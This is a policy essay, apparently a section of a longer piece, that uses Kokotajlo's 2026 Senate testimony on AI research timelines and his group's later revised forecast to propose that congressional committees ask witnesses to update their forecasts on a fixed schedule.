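Kokotajlo's testimony is a better test because his forecast was numerical and changed within six weeks. He testified on 30 September 2026 at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs about AI agents that attack computer systems (*Rogue AI*, 2026). On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which he leads, published forecasts with shorter timelines.

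| | Spoken testimony, 30 September | Group's update, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI can "do the whole research process, not just the coding" | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Probability and date | About 50 percent by the end of 2028 | "Likely" at some point in 2027 |
| Condition | None stated | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
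| Whose forecast | His own | All the update's authors |

The two events are similar but not identical. An AI system that carried out every step of research badly would satisfy the September wording but not the November definition, since no company would give up the best human team for it. Kokotajlo probably meant the stricter event. According to Lifland and colleagues, he had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, the same probability and date as in his testimony.

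Kokotajlo's five-minute talk to the senators left out an important condition of his forecast. In August, his group had announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before, and that some of its members had been making that assumption while its published notes implied the opposite. After giving his forecast, Kokotajlo asked the senators to intervene and slow the companies down. If they did, the forecast would no longer apply.

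A senator who used the September forecast in December would be relying on odds well below the updated ones. If the chance of success were the same every month, 50 percent by the end of 2028 would imply about 32 percent by the end of 2027. The update puts the 2027 figure above 50 percent, which by the same arithmetic raises the 2028 figure to at least 73 percent. A bill that takes effect in January 2028 would probably be in time under the September forecast but too late under the update.

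The evidence suggests that the September forecast was honest and that this was an update, not a correction. The group's main new evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which it estimated that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past. In August, Kokotajlo's own model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks many forecasters should have updated months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting about themselves. He also disagrees with the new forecast and puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. The subcommittee should therefore treat the update as one group's revised opinion.

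When Kokotajlo's group announced its new forecast, it published the change and its reasons on its website the same day. No rule required him to send the update to the subcommittee. He may have written to it privately, but the hearing page only offers each witness's statement as a download and has no place for later changes, so a senator's aide who starts from that page in 2027 has no reason to look for a newer forecast.

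### A standing request

A committee doesn't need new legislation to get forecasts updated. When it invites a witness, it can ask them to keep every forecast in their testimony up to date until the forecast's deadline passes, or for three years if there is no deadline. The request should set fixed dates for updates as well as events that trigger them, because the witness may not notice a triggering event.

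| When the witness should write | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They learn that a fact they gave was wrong at the time | 7 days | Clapper's answer in 2013 |
| They or their employer give anyone else a different figure for the same event | 14 days | Kokotajlo, by 24 November 2026; Anthropic's 50 gigawatts, in August 2025 |
| A condition of the forecast fails | 14 days | Developers agree to slow down |
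| Nothing has happened | 31 January and 31 July | "No change" is a complete answer |

Fixed dates alone would have been too slow for Kokotajlo, because on this calendar the subcommittee would have received his new forecast at the end of January, almost twelve weeks late. More frequent dates would be hard to keep, even for a group whose main work is forecasting. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project tentatively planned to revise its forecasts every quarter, but it published the next revision in August and blamed part of the delay on its other publications.

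Staff should publish each reply on the hearing page beside the original statement, which should stay unchanged. Each entry should give the old forecast, the new one, the date and the reason for the change, classified as an error, new evidence or a changed condition. Readers can then tell whether a witness was correcting a mistake, such as misreading a document, or had learned something new. The committee can score both versions in its register of forecasts, each for the period when it stood.

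A witness with ten forecasts who spends half an hour on each, twice a year, would spend ten hours a year on them. That is trivial for a developer with a policy department but a burden for an academic who testified once as a favour, so the committee could require individuals to send only the triggered letters. If an employee leaves, the company should take over the forecasts they made in its name.

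Legal review of an update would cost a company more than filling in the form. Each update is a new statement that an opponent can quote, and a company selling shares has to be careful about what it publishes on its prospects. The committee's request should let such a company answer by citing the relevant passage of its prospectus. The committee could also borrow from the safe harbour in securities law and announce that it will not treat a changed forecast as evidence that the earlier one was dishonest. Members of the other party might ignore that promise at the next hearing, but a witness could quote it in response.

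Witnesses may also respond by giving fewer numbers, so the request should cover vague forecasts too. A witness who said "could" would then have to confirm twice a year that "could" is still the right word. A request sent only to witnesses does not cover executives who decline to testify, and each extra duty gives them another reason to decline. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the September hearing, said Altman had declined an invitation to it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chairs should therefore send the same request to companies that decline, asking about forecasts they have made elsewhere.

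Either chamber could go further and require the updates in its rules. Section 1001 would then probably apply to false updates, because they would be documents that a rule requires people to submit. The threat of prosecution would make deliberate deception riskier, but it would also give lawyers a reason to remove anything substantive from every update. A voluntary request is a better first step, and Kokotajlo is a good first person to ask, since he has already published his new forecast and his reasons for it.
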